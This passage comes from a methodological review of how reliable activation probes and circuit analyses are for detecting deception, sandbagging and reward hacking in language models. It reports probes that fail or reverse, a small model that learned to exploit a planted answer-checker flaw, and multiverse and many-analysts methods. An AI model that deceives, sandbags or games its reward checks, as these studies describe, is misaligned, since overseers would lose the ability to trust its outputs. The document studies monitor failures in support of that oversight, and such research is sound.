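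That assumption can fail even when the detector is refitted to each model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fitted lie detectors separately to each model and set the thresholds to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They then tested the detectors on lies that a prompt had requested and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. The table gives median results for two activation probes. One reads the model's activations during its answer, and the other reads them during its reply when asked whether it lied.

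| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On the trained lies, the two probes have the same AUROC, but the one that reads the answer has a balanced accuracy barely above chance. Its scores still contain some information about lying, but applying its threshold discards most of it.

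A 1% false-positive rate can be calculated over answers or over tokens. The probe that reads the answer follows a design that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published in 2025. Apollo reported that its probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in a set of role-playing dialogues at a 1% false-positive rate. According to the published description, the probe averages its scores over the tokens of each answer, and the threshold is the value that 1% of the calibration answers exceed. But the released code pooled the tokens of all the calibration answers and set the threshold at the value that 1% of those tokens exceeded. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published result only by copying the code. When they followed the description, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers.

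The drop in recall implies that the pooled threshold was the lower of the two, so it must have flagged more than 1% of the calibration answers. This can happen when short answers score high. Suppose 980 calibration answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring near 0, and another 20 have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short answers make up 2% of the answers but only 0.05% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile is 3 for answers and near 0 for tokens.

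The discrepancy didn't affect AUROC. Using the scores Apollo had released, another experimenter recalculated nine AUROCs it had published, between 0.96 and 0.999, and got exactly the same values.

### When the ranking reverses

The same experimenter tested whether probes of this kind carry over between datasets. The experiment used three Llama models and two Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and three of Apollo's datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Each small model read answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written, so all the text was off-policy. The experimenter fitted a new logistic regression for each model and dataset, at a layer about 27% of the way through the model, and applied it unchanged to the other two datasets.

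The average AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across models. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, it averaged 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging.

| Model | AUROC, role-playing probe on sandbagging | AUROC with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
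| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

These probes perform well below chance because they consistently rank deceptive answers below honest ones. Multiplying every score by −1 would make them fairly good detectors, but only someone with labeled sandbagging answers could know that, because no one can tell from the scores alone whether the deceptive answers are at the top or the bottom. Flipping the sign for every new dataset wouldn't work either, since 19 of the 30 cross-dataset AUROCs were 0.5 or higher.

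Ten labeled answers of each kind would usually be enough to reveal a probe this strongly reversed. But using those labels to correct the sign makes the test a refitted one, though with very little fitting. Picking the better sign and reporting the AUROC on the same answers also inflates the result. With 50 answers of each kind, a useless probe would average an AUROC of about 0.55 when the sign is picked this way.

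The cause of the reversal is uncertain. The role-playing answers are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice, so the probes may have learned something about format or style. The reversal also depends partly on which tokens the probe averages. In the pooling experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, it disappeared when the probe averaged only the last four tokens.

All five models, from two families, gave the same misleading result. If the same flawed examples are used for every family, then agreement between families is weak evidence that a probe has found deception or reward hacking.

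### What a detector scores when there is nothing to find

A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but a search for the best layer can beat that by luck. One fairer baseline is the score from repeating the whole analysis, including the layer search, with randomly shuffled labels. If the best of 32 layers reaches 0.62 by luck, it will tend to do so with shuffled labels too. But shuffling also breaks any link between hacking and length, so this baseline can't reveal whether a probe is detecting length instead of hacking.

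An untrained network provides a harder test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without proper correction for multiple tests found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. The paper proposes running each analysis on networks with random weights as well. The test compares the observed result, $T_{\text{obs}}$, with results from $B$ randomized networks:

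$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized results at least as high as } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomized networks and none as good as the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on the random copies can do this well because the copies still pass on information about their input words, and words like "terrible" reveal a lot about a review. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the trained model's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

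A reward-hacking probe should be more accurate than the same probe on an untrained network. A program that hacks with an always-equal object contains the text `__eq__`, which a probe on an untrained Llama might also detect. If the reward-hacking probe isn't more accurate, the trained model may still represent hacking, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations among its controls. This control is informative for a frozen direction, but not for a difference of means refitted after the rotation, because the refitted direction gives the same scores as before.

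### Detectors that read only the text

A more practical comparison is with a detector that has no access to activations. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used a laptop to train a text model with about 14 million parameters to recognize reward hacking in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs in which AI agents solve command-line tasks. The model reads the agent's commands, their output and the agent's written reasoning. On 442 held-out runs, it had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. The gap was much larger at a 5% false-positive rate, where the small model caught 91% of the hacking runs and GPT-5.4 caught 71%.

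An activation probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would add little to such a detector on these runs. Any advantage would have to come from cases where the text contains less evidence of misbehavior. When Terminal-Wrench removed the agents' messages and left only commands and output, the AUROC of its language-model judges fell from 0.947 to 0.917, and recall at 5% false positives fell from 62% to 44%. Belenky and colleagues trained a version of the small model without the written reasoning, and its AUROC was only 0.763.

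Text baselines can also reveal faults in the data. The agents in the hacking runs had a prompt telling them to hack, and when it was left in the transcripts, a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97. Terminal-Wrench includes a version with the prompt removed and the messages rewritten, but a language model still found references to the hacking assignment in 34% of those runs, and Belenky and colleagues dropped them. An activation probe would probably detect the same leak in any model family given the transcripts.

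The probes in *AgentDecept* are close to being text detectors. Gemini wrote the reports and GLM-4.7-Flash only read the transcripts, so GLM's activations can't reflect anything Gemini computed but didn't write down.

Sometimes even a text classifier is more than the task needs. One experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The experimenter planted a flaw in the answer checker, which also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, such as 25 for 20 − 5.

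The model never found this flaw by itself. The experimenter then printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the answer matches the hint | 1.000 |
| Probe on the average activation over the answer, best layer | 0.998 |
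| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own output | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.54 |

The probe passes the shuffled-label test easily, but it is no better than a string comparison. It also gives almost no warning before the model starts to answer. The experimenter then required several lines of working before the answer, to try to produce a hack that would be harder to see. The model instead learned to solve the problems honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

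This experiment used a very small model on a toy task, with one training run per condition, which is too little evidence to conclude that hidden hacks are rare. But it shows that a near-perfect AUROC can be worthless in practice if the hacks are obvious. Implicit hacking, where the written reasoning hides the exploit, would better test what activations add.

### Traces of fine-tuning

A probe can also beat every text detector by detecting something other than misbehavior. Wilhelm and colleagues labeled texts by adapter, so their monitor may be detecting traces of fine-tuning instead of hacking.

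Such traces are easy to find after narrow fine-tuning (further training on a single kind of material). In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They ran each model on random web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average change revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added this change to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking.

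They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 30 of the 33 models (91%). An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

A hack adapter may well carry a trace of this kind on everything it writes. A classifier that detected the trace would separate the adapters nearly perfectly in Llama, Qwen and probably Falcon, because the traces appear across architectures. Refitting the method in more families therefore wouldn't reveal the mistake. An analyst could check by feeding the same neutral text to both adapters. If the monitor still gives the hack adapter higher scores, it is at least partly detecting the fine-tuning.

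Wilhelm and colleagues trained adapters on mixtures with different shares of hacking data, and the monitor's scores generally rose with that share. This only partly shows that the monitor detects hacking rather than traces of the training data, because those traces should also grow with the amount of that data. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text weakened such traces substantially, even with one unrelated document for every ten on the subject.

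The F1 scores are better evidence because they compare the monitor with GPT-4o's labels for individual answers. A monitor that flagged every answer from the 5% adapters would match the reported F1 scores of 0.760 to 0.907 only if 61 to 83% of those answers were hacks. That share seems high for models with so little hacking in their training data, so the monitor probably distinguishes some hacks from honest answers by the same adapter. The AUROC within each adapter would test this more directly.

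Comparing hacked and honest answers from the same version of a model is cleaner, because both groups come from the same weights and a constant trace of fine-tuning can't separate them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test on 553 answers from one updated model has this advantage. The groups can still differ in length and subject, though using hacked and honest answers to the same problem would remove part of that difference.

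**Causal tests.** Ablation can measure how much a direction contributes to hacking. Let $H_w$ be the hack rate after ablating the direction and $\bar{H}_{\text{random}}$ the average rate after ablating random directions instead. The causal effect is

$$\text{effect} = \bar{H}_{\text{random}} - H_w$$

Suppose a model hacks on 40% of tasks, on 36% after a random ablation and on 15% after ablation of the hacking direction. Almost any disturbance lowers the rate a little, so the effect of ablating the hacking direction is measured from 36% and comes to 21 percentage points. The original rate also matters when comparing families, because a 21-point drop would eliminate most of the hacking in a model that hacks on 25% of tasks but less than a quarter of it in one that hacks on 90%.

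The choice of random directions can make this test too easy. Minder and colleagues point out that a randomly drawn vector may lie almost entirely in a part of the activation space that later layers don't use, so removing it does nothing. They instead use the difference between the model's activations at two random positions in ordinary text, which is more likely to lie where the model's computation takes place. They used 64 of these differences as a baseline for the effect of fine-tuning traces on next-token prediction, and randomly drawn vectors had even smaller effects than the differences did.

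Their experiment also shows why a causal test doesn't fully answer the fine-tuning objection. When they replaced the part of the activations along the trace with its value from before fine-tuning, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the traces do affect what the models write. Ablating a trace in a hack adapter could therefore reduce hacking by undoing some of the fine-tuning, even if the trace had no specific connection to reward hacking.

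Combining a causal test with a contrast within one model avoids most of this problem. Beigi and colleagues came close to this by taking their directions from a single checkpoint. Ablating those directions reduced hacking but barely affected ordinary coding, which is hard to explain as a general reversal of training. They ran this experiment in one Qwen model. Repeating it in Llama or Falcon would test whether the effect of ablation, as well as the AUROC, holds in another family.

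## Multiverse analysis of a signature claim

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analytic choices (such as the 540 probes counted earlier), or a random sample of those combinations, and reports all the results. Each complete combination is called a specification.

The method comes from psychology. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues demonstrated it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), using a published study of fertility and religiosity. The study had found that single women were less religious if they were at a fertile point in their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. To get this result from questionnaires, the original researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counts as single and whom to exclude.

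Steegen and colleagues listed reasonable alternatives, many of them taken from the same research group's other papers, which gave 180 combinations. They removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those in which women were excluded by one measure of cycle length but their cycles were dated by another. Only 7 of the remaining 120 specifications gave a statistically significant result. In a second, larger sample, 88 of 210 did, and much depended on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. A clearer question would have removed that choice, just as a precise rule for labeling failed attempts at cheating would remove one choice from studies of reward hacking.

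### Plotting and testing the whole set

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a standard plot and a significance test for the whole set of results. An analysis of this kind has five steps:

1. List the decisions and, for each one, the options that a competent analyst could defend.
2. Cross the options, then remove combinations that are invalid, inconsistent or redundant.
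3. Run every remaining specification, or a random sample if there are too many.
4. Sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, marking under each result the options that produced it.
5. Shuffle the labels many times, rerun every specification on each shuffled dataset, and compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

The marks under the curve show which decisions affect the result. For example, if nearly all the low results come from one way of averaging tokens, the marks for that method will bunch at the low end.

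One of their examples was a study that had reported more deaths from hurricanes with feminine names, supposedly because people take such storms less seriously. They built 1,728 specifications, which differed in the storms excluded, the measure of femininity, the type of regression and other details. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 37 were statistically significant. The researchers then shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of 500 shuffled datasets, so the real result was not unusual ($p = 0.85$).

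Without this test, agreement between specifications can mislead. In the hurricane data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates (98.6%) had the predicted sign, but shuffled datasets were often just as one-sided, and the test of the sign gave a $p$ of 0.16. Every specification analyzes much the same storms, so an accident in the data can push nearly all the estimates in one direction. The test can also support a finding. In a field experiment on hiring, 85 of 90 specifications found that applicants with distinctively Black names got significantly fewer callbacks, and the test gave a $p$ below 0.002.

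The journal version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), includes a simulation in which the data violated the assumptions of the regression. As a result, each of five specifications produced false positives more than 40% of the time. A joint test of the five, based on resampled data, had a false-positive rate of about 5%.

No test can correct for options that the analyst left out. In their hurricane grid, Simonsohn and colleagues varied which extreme storms to exclude but did not add tropical storms, which also have names and cause deaths and would have more than doubled the sample. They considered adding them a sensible check but left it out because few studies can expand their data so easily.

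Two teams can therefore build different grids and reach different conclusions. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe such a case. One team ran a specification curve analysis of digital technology use and well-being among adolescents, and concluded that any association was small. Another team objected to some of the choices, ran its own analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

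Rohrer and colleagues conclude that a multiverse is valuable for criticism and reflection but should not be taken too seriously for settling a question. To cast doubt on a published signature, a critic only has to show that other plausible choices would have changed the conclusion. Showing that a signature is robust is harder, because readers also have to accept the grid of analysis choices. Pre-registering the grid, or asking independent teams to propose the options, makes it harder to tilt the analysis toward a preferred answer.

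### Flip rate and modal share

Two numbers summarize how much the conclusion depends on the specification. The flip rate, $F$, is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions. The modal share, $\pi^*$, is the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion. If $N$ specifications produce a conclusion and $n_c$ of them give conclusion $c$, then

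$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} \qquad \pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose that 70 of 100 specifications lead to the conclusion that a signature holds in Llama, and 30 to the conclusion that it doesn't. The modal share is 0.70, and the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{70 \times 69 + 30 \times 29}{100 \times 99} = 1 - \frac{5{,}700}{9{,}900} \approx 0.42$$

Two analysts who each picked a specification at random would disagree 42% of the time. That is close to the worst possible result, because the flip rate $F$ can't go much above 0.5 with only two possible conclusions. With $k$ possible conclusions the maximum is about $1 - 1/k$, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing $k$.

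$F$ can also change while the modal share stays the same. If the 30 specifications outside the majority each gave a conclusion different from all the others, the modal share would still be 0.70 but $F$ would rise to 0.51.

The modal share depends on which analyses are in the grid, so a share of 0.70 is not a 70% chance that the signature is real. Rohrer and colleagues warn against the "illusion of probability" that such a share can create. Suppose a grid has two classifiers, and the signature holds with logistic regression but not with the difference of means, so the share that holds is 50%. If the analyst adds three more versions of logistic regression with slightly different penalties on large weights, and the signature holds with each, the share rises to 80% without any new evidence.

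*Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), recommends measuring how similar the specifications' datasets are, so that analysts don't count near-duplicates as independent confirmation. For probes, an analyst could report how strongly the specifications' scores correlate across answers.

### Thousands of circuits for one behavior

The most detailed multiverse analysis of an interpretability method concerns circuits, not activation directions. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether, if companies used circuits for this documentation, two competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool would file the same explanation.

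Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, in which the model has to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, the right name is "Anna" after "Anna and Paul reached the office, and Paul handed the keys to". The grid crossed seven choices, and every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

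| Choice | Options planned | $F$ with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 0.594 |
| How to switch connections off | 7 | 0.701 |
| Objective used to search for the circuit | 7 | 0.702 |
| Threshold for an adequate circuit | 3 | 0.707 |
| How to alter the text for comparison | 4 | 0.709 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 0.723 |
| Random seed | 5 | 0.731 |

Combining every option would have given 23,520 specifications. But two of the seven ways to switch off connections never use the altered text, so varying the text would only have produced duplicates. Removing these left 18,480. One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, and excluding it left 15,840.

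Mahale compared circuits using a claim map, a fixed rule that turns each result into a conclusion. The map was a short program that described each circuit by where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed), which allowed nine possible claims. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because the model's inconsistency would have added to the flip rate.

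Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. Their flip rate was 0.732 (95% interval 0.725 to 0.738), well above the pre-registered limit of 0.20 and close to 0.889, the maximum possible with nine claims. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behavior came from a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it came from a sparse circuit in late layers. These two claims contradict each other, yet an analyst could defend either one.

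**Fixing one choice.** The last column of the table counts only pairs of specifications that agree on the choice in question. Fixing the metric, for example, sorts the specifications into four groups. If group $g$ contains $P_g$ pairs of specifications and has a flip rate of $F_g$, the combined figure is the average over groups, weighted by their numbers of pairs:

$$F_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g P_g F_g}{\sum_g P_g}$$

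Agreeing on a metric lowers the flip rate most, but only to 0.594. Agreeing on the random seed, which selects the prompts in this analysis, barely lowers it.

**Missing claims.** The other 8,279 specifications (52.3%) gave no claim because no circuit met the threshold. The comprehensiveness metric lost only 0.3% of its specifications this way, while the sufficiency metric lost 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%, so the modal share partly reflects which claims that metric tends to produce. The main finding still holds if "no adequate circuit" counts as a conclusion, but that conclusion becomes the most common one, with a modal share of 0.52, and the flip rate becomes about 0.67.

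**Circuit size.** The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections. Size was an outcome of the analysis rather than one of the seven choices, but it had more influence than any of them. Comparing only circuits of the same size cut the flip rate to 0.275. Also removing size from the claim, so that only the layers mattered, lowered it to 0.271. Analysts with equally large circuits would thus still disagree 27% of the time about where the behavior is located.

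Even that figure is an average over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, but for every smaller size the flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58.

**Random circuits.** Mahale also replaced each circuit with the same number of randomly chosen connections and repeated this 1,000 times. The random circuits had a flip rate of 0.677, lower than the 0.732 for the real ones. Taken at face value, this would mean circuit discovery is less consistent than picking connections at random.

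Holding size fixed reverses the comparison, giving 0.275 for the discovered circuits and 0.423 for the random ones. A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of GPT-2 small, so it always yields the same claim. About 45% of the specifications had circuits that large, and their perfect agreement lowered the pooled figure. The reversal does not hold at every size, since discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections and less consistent between 500 and 2,000.

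Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different structures can do the same job, in which case a high flip rate might matter little. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but this was barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

The low agreement may be partly because many of the circuits were poor. Accuracy was as low as 0.51 at the smallest sizes and reached 0.95 at the largest, and a third of the claims came from circuits with only 10 connections. A careful analyst who considers a circuit that is right half the time inadequate would have rejected many of the specifications in the grid. Mahale argues that each setting comes from published work, so someone might well use it. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest and most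 accurate circuits, so weak circuits can't fully explain the low agreement.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026. Larger models have more layers and components, which could raise or lower the flip rate.

### Noise in the data and agreement across settings

Two specifications can also disagree because the dataset is small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average computed from a survey. A connection's importance is how much the output changes when the researchers alter that connection, and it varies by input. When they computed it exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. With a widely used fast approximation, the standard deviation often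 exceeded the mean.

They measured the effect on whole circuits with a bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats, to make a new dataset of the same size. They did this 100 times for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of the resulting circuits for the same model and task had an overlap of 0.56, where 1 would mean identical circuits. The average overlap was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with reworded prompts. The bootstrap figure may be lower because a bootstrap dataset typically contains about 63% of the distinct examples in the original.

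Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. On a task where Llama has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations. Six gave circuits that differed from the full model on 19 or 20% of inputs, so these six seemed equally good. Yet the overlap with the most typical of the seven circuits was as low as 0.086. This could mean that several circuits explain the behavior equally well, but they note that noise or approximation error could produce the same pattern. They suggest reporting the average overlap under resampling, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

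Resampling is just as useful for probes. With 50 hacked and 50 honest answers, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. If a signature counts as holding at 0.80 or above, two specifications scoring 0.81 and 0.79 count as a flip, although the difference may be due to chance. An analyst can estimate how much of $F$ is due to noise by rerunning each specification on resampled programming problems and recording how often its conclusion changes.

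Instead of only measuring disagreement, researchers can keep the part of the result on which the specifications agree. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts from a graph of how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. To get a readable circuit, analysts prune the graph by setting one cutoff for features and another for the connections between them. Parekh prunes the same graph with $B$ different pairs of cutoffs and gives each connection $e$ a stability score:

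$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of prunings that keep } e}{B}$$

Connections with a score of 1 form the core. Those with scores from 0.5 to just under 1 are possible alternatives, and Parekh treats the rest as noise.

The cutoffs have to be strict in different ways. If each pruning is only a stricter version of the one before, the core is the result of the strictest one, and the others add nothing. Similarly, a monitor that required an answer to be flagged at false-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5% would give the same results as one that used only the 1% rate, because every answer flagged at 1% is also flagged at the other two.

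Parekh tested the method on 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. With nine prunings, the core was about one-fortieth the size of all the circuits combined but kept 81% of the total connection strength in Gemma and 89% in Llama. In a causal test, copying the core's activations from another prompt shifted the output toward that prompt's answer by 19.4 on average. The average shift was 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for every feature that appeared in any of the circuits.

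In Gemma, the result depended on the number of prunings. The core kept more connection strength than a random selection of the same size on 37 of 50 prompts with nine prunings, but on only 20 with five, so the random selection usually did better with five. In Llama, the core kept more on all 20 prompts with either number. Parekh varied only the two cutoffs, on short factual prompts, so a connection in the core could still disappear under a different metric or way of altering the text.

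*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar idea to the data. It searches for a circuit in each of 1,000 subsamples and leaves out neurons on which the results are split. The resulting circuits were smaller and more accurate than those from a simple majority vote.

For activation signatures, the counterpart of a core would be the set of answers that rank as hacks under nearly all specifications. A researcher could read those answers to see what they share. If they all contain a rewritten test function, the specifications may give similar results because they all detect that text.

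### Building the multiverse for a signature

A multiverse of reward-hacking probes needs its own claim map. Circuits differ in structure, so Mahale's map described where they were and how large. A probe produces scores, and the map has to turn them into a conclusion such as "the signature holds in this model". A reasonable map might have four outcomes:

- **Holds:** on held-out problems, the probe's AUROC is at least 0.80 and clearly higher than that of a detector that reads only the text.
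- **Reversed:** the AUROC is clearly below 0.5.
- **Absent:** the AUROC is clearly below 0.80 but not reversed, or clearly no better than the text detector's.
- **Inconclusive:** the data are too few to decide.

Including "reversed" matters because some deception probes ranked honest answers above deceptive ones, which is different from finding nothing. The comparison with a text detector matters because the shuffling test can rule out chance as the explanation, but not differences in length or wording.

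The cut-off of 0.80 is arbitrary, and changing it can change the result. Suppose that, leaving the text detector aside, 70 of 100 specifications have an AUROC of at least 0.80 and 95 have at least 0.60. If each specification either meets the cut-off or doesn't, $F$ is 0.42 at 0.80 and 0.10 at 0.60. Mahale checked for similar sensitivity by changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits, and the flip rate stayed between 0.70 and 0.77. For probes, an analyst can plot $F$ against the cut-off.

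A multiverse can exaggerate disagreement by treating options that answer different questions as interchangeable. Rohrer and colleagues describe a large multiverse in political science that seemed to show that results varied enormously. Once a critic fixed the exact quantity to estimate, much of the variation turned out to come from models that were not justified for estimating it.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) proposed sorting options before crossing them, and Short and colleagues build on their scheme. Options are equivalent if there is good reason to expect them to answer the same question about equally well. They are nonequivalent if they measure something different or if one is predictably worse, and some cases are uncertain. Only equivalent options clearly belong in one multiverse. For uncertain ones, Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice is to run separate multiverses and compare them.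 Applied to reward hacking, the sorting might look like this:

| Choice | Likely status | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the problems into training and test sets | Equivalent | Cross with everything else |
| Layer at 50% or 66% depth | Uncertain | Report results for each |
| Average over all tokens or over the eight highest scores | Uncertain | Report results for each |
| Attempted shortcut or successful hack | Nonequivalent | Treat as two questions |
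| AUROC or recall at 1% false positives | Nonequivalent | Treat as two questions |

Deciding which analysis options are equivalent takes judgment, so researchers who want a particular answer could call an inconvenient option nonequivalent. Writing down the reasons for each decision before running the probes limits this.

**Weak specifications.** Even options that address the same question can differ in sensitivity, and enough insensitive ones will obscure a real effect. Suppose a signature is real, and 54 of 60 well-suited specifications find it, but only 8 of 40 poorly suited ones do. Overall, 62 of 100 specifications find it and $F$ is 0.48, so the result looks fragile. Among the well-suited specifications alone, $F$ is 0.18.

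The analyst can't fix this by dropping every specification with a low AUROC for hacking, because that would guarantee a favorable result. Short and colleagues also warn against choosing specifications by the size of the effect they find. A better check is to test each specification on a different property that is already known to be present. For example, the analyst could require each specification to detect false statements in the same model before using it to look for reward hacking. A specification that fails this check provides little evidence about reward hacking either way.

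**Models and tasks.** It might seem natural to add "Llama or Qwen" to the grid as one more choice. But two ways of averaging tokens are two attempts to measure the same thing in the same model, and a different model is a different thing to measure. Disagreement between averaging methods counts against the finding. Disagreement between models may be the finding. Pooling them hides the difference, as two made-up cases with 100 specifications per family show:

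| | Llama: specifications that hold | Qwen: specifications that hold | $F$ within each family | Pooled $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature specific to Llama | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Result depends on the analysis | 50 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the top row, every analyst would agree that Llama has the signature and Qwen doesn't, while in the bottom row analysts would disagree about both models. Because the pooled flip rate is the same in both rows, $F$ should be computed separately for each model, and likewise for each task, using the within-group formula if a single figure is needed.

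The bottom row doesn't show whether the signature holds under the same 50 specifications in both families. If it does, some analytic choice probably determines the result in both. If it doesn't, the choice affects the result differently in each family, as training on MASK did for lie detectors in Llama and Qwen. Comparing the families one specification at a time shows which is the case. This requires each option to mean the same thing in every model, so layers should be matched by relative depth rather than by number.

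Models also differ from analytic choices in what the analyst wants to infer. A claim that a signature is general covers untested model families, whereas nobody needs a conclusion about every possible way to average tokens. Running 10,000 specifications on Llama and Qwen still provides evidence from only two families.

Most of the work in running a multiverse analysis is generating and labeling the answers. Once the activations are stored, changing the layer, tokens or classifier requires only fitting another small probe. The shuffling test repeats every fit for each shuffle, so 1,080 specifications and 500 shuffles take 540,000 fits per model. Each shuffle should exchange labels only between answers to the same programming problem, because otherwise it also breaks the link between hacking and problem difficulty. If the grid includes two definitions of a hack, both labels for an answer should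 move together.

A random sample of specifications is often enough to estimate the modal share. If the true share is 0.70, the estimate from a sample of 200 will usually be within about six percentage points of it.

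## Many-analysts studies and what they would add

A multiverse analysis contains only the options its author thinks of, and the author has already decided what the question means. In a many-analysts study, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each chooses its own method. The teams may therefore try options that nobody would have included in a multiverse analysis, and they may interpret the question differently.

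A grid can leave out some options because nobody noticed making a choice. For example, the code for Apollo's deception probe set the threshold over tokens, contrary to the published description. A grid built from that description would have omitted the option used to produce the published result. Another team writing its own code has a fair chance of exposing such a choice, because its numbers won't match the published ones.

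### What teams found in the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same data on 146,028 player-referee pairs. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in that direction, and nine found no significant difference. The flip rate, meaning the share of team pairs that disagreed, was therefore 0.44. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

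The teams adjusted for 21 combinations of variables, such as a player's position, height and club. After seeing the results, they argued about whether to adjust for club, because the data gave only a player's current club while the red-card counts covered the player's whole career. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave one another's methods did not readily explain why their results differed.

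The closest precedent for activation data comes from brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task. Like a language model's activations, a scan consists of a huge number of correlated measurements, which analysts must clean, combine and compare to answer such a question. According to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, a later dataset paper, no two of the 70 teams processed the scans the same way.

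According to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 6% to 84% of teams answered yes, depending on the question. These shares correspond to flip rates from about 0.11, on questions where nearly every team answered no, to 0.47 on the most divisive question.

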